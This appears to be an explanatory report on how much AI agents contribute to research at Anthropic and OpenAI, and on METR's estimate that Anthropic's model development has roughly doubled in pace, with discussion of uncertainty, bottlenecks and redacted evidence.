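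These percentages describe tasks, which differ in importance, so leading a quarter of the tasks doesn't necessarily make Claude responsible for a quarter of the progress. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*, an agent based on Claude also did the sorting, cataloguing 15,000 tasks. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists using AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the risks Anthropic acknowledges.

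In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an intern-level research assistant was plausible by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had met the first of these goals, by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

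By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, although an agent may not accomplish as much in eight hours as a person does. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote, which fits Anthropic's evidence that AI is better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI notes that they had much more computing power, so the agents don't account for the whole increase.

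### Whether development is getting faster

If AI contributes so much, new models should be arriving faster or improving by more. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

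Anthropic then gave METR's staff access to internal data and about fifteen interviews between August and October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models have gained points on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

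The estimate depends on which models are included. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), different ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who leaves out unreleased models can still argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from one jump.

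METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive. METR (2026) had warned in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

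Both figures could still be roughly right. If AI makes 80% of a job ten times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes only 3.6 times as fast, and no further speedup of that 80% could make it more than 5 times as fast. Anthropic already has this problem, because its engineers now write code faster than people can review it. METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times while working on the question and isn't confident in its current view.

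Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a reply from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify and promised a company report. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI is speeding up the research. He said METR also concluded that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.
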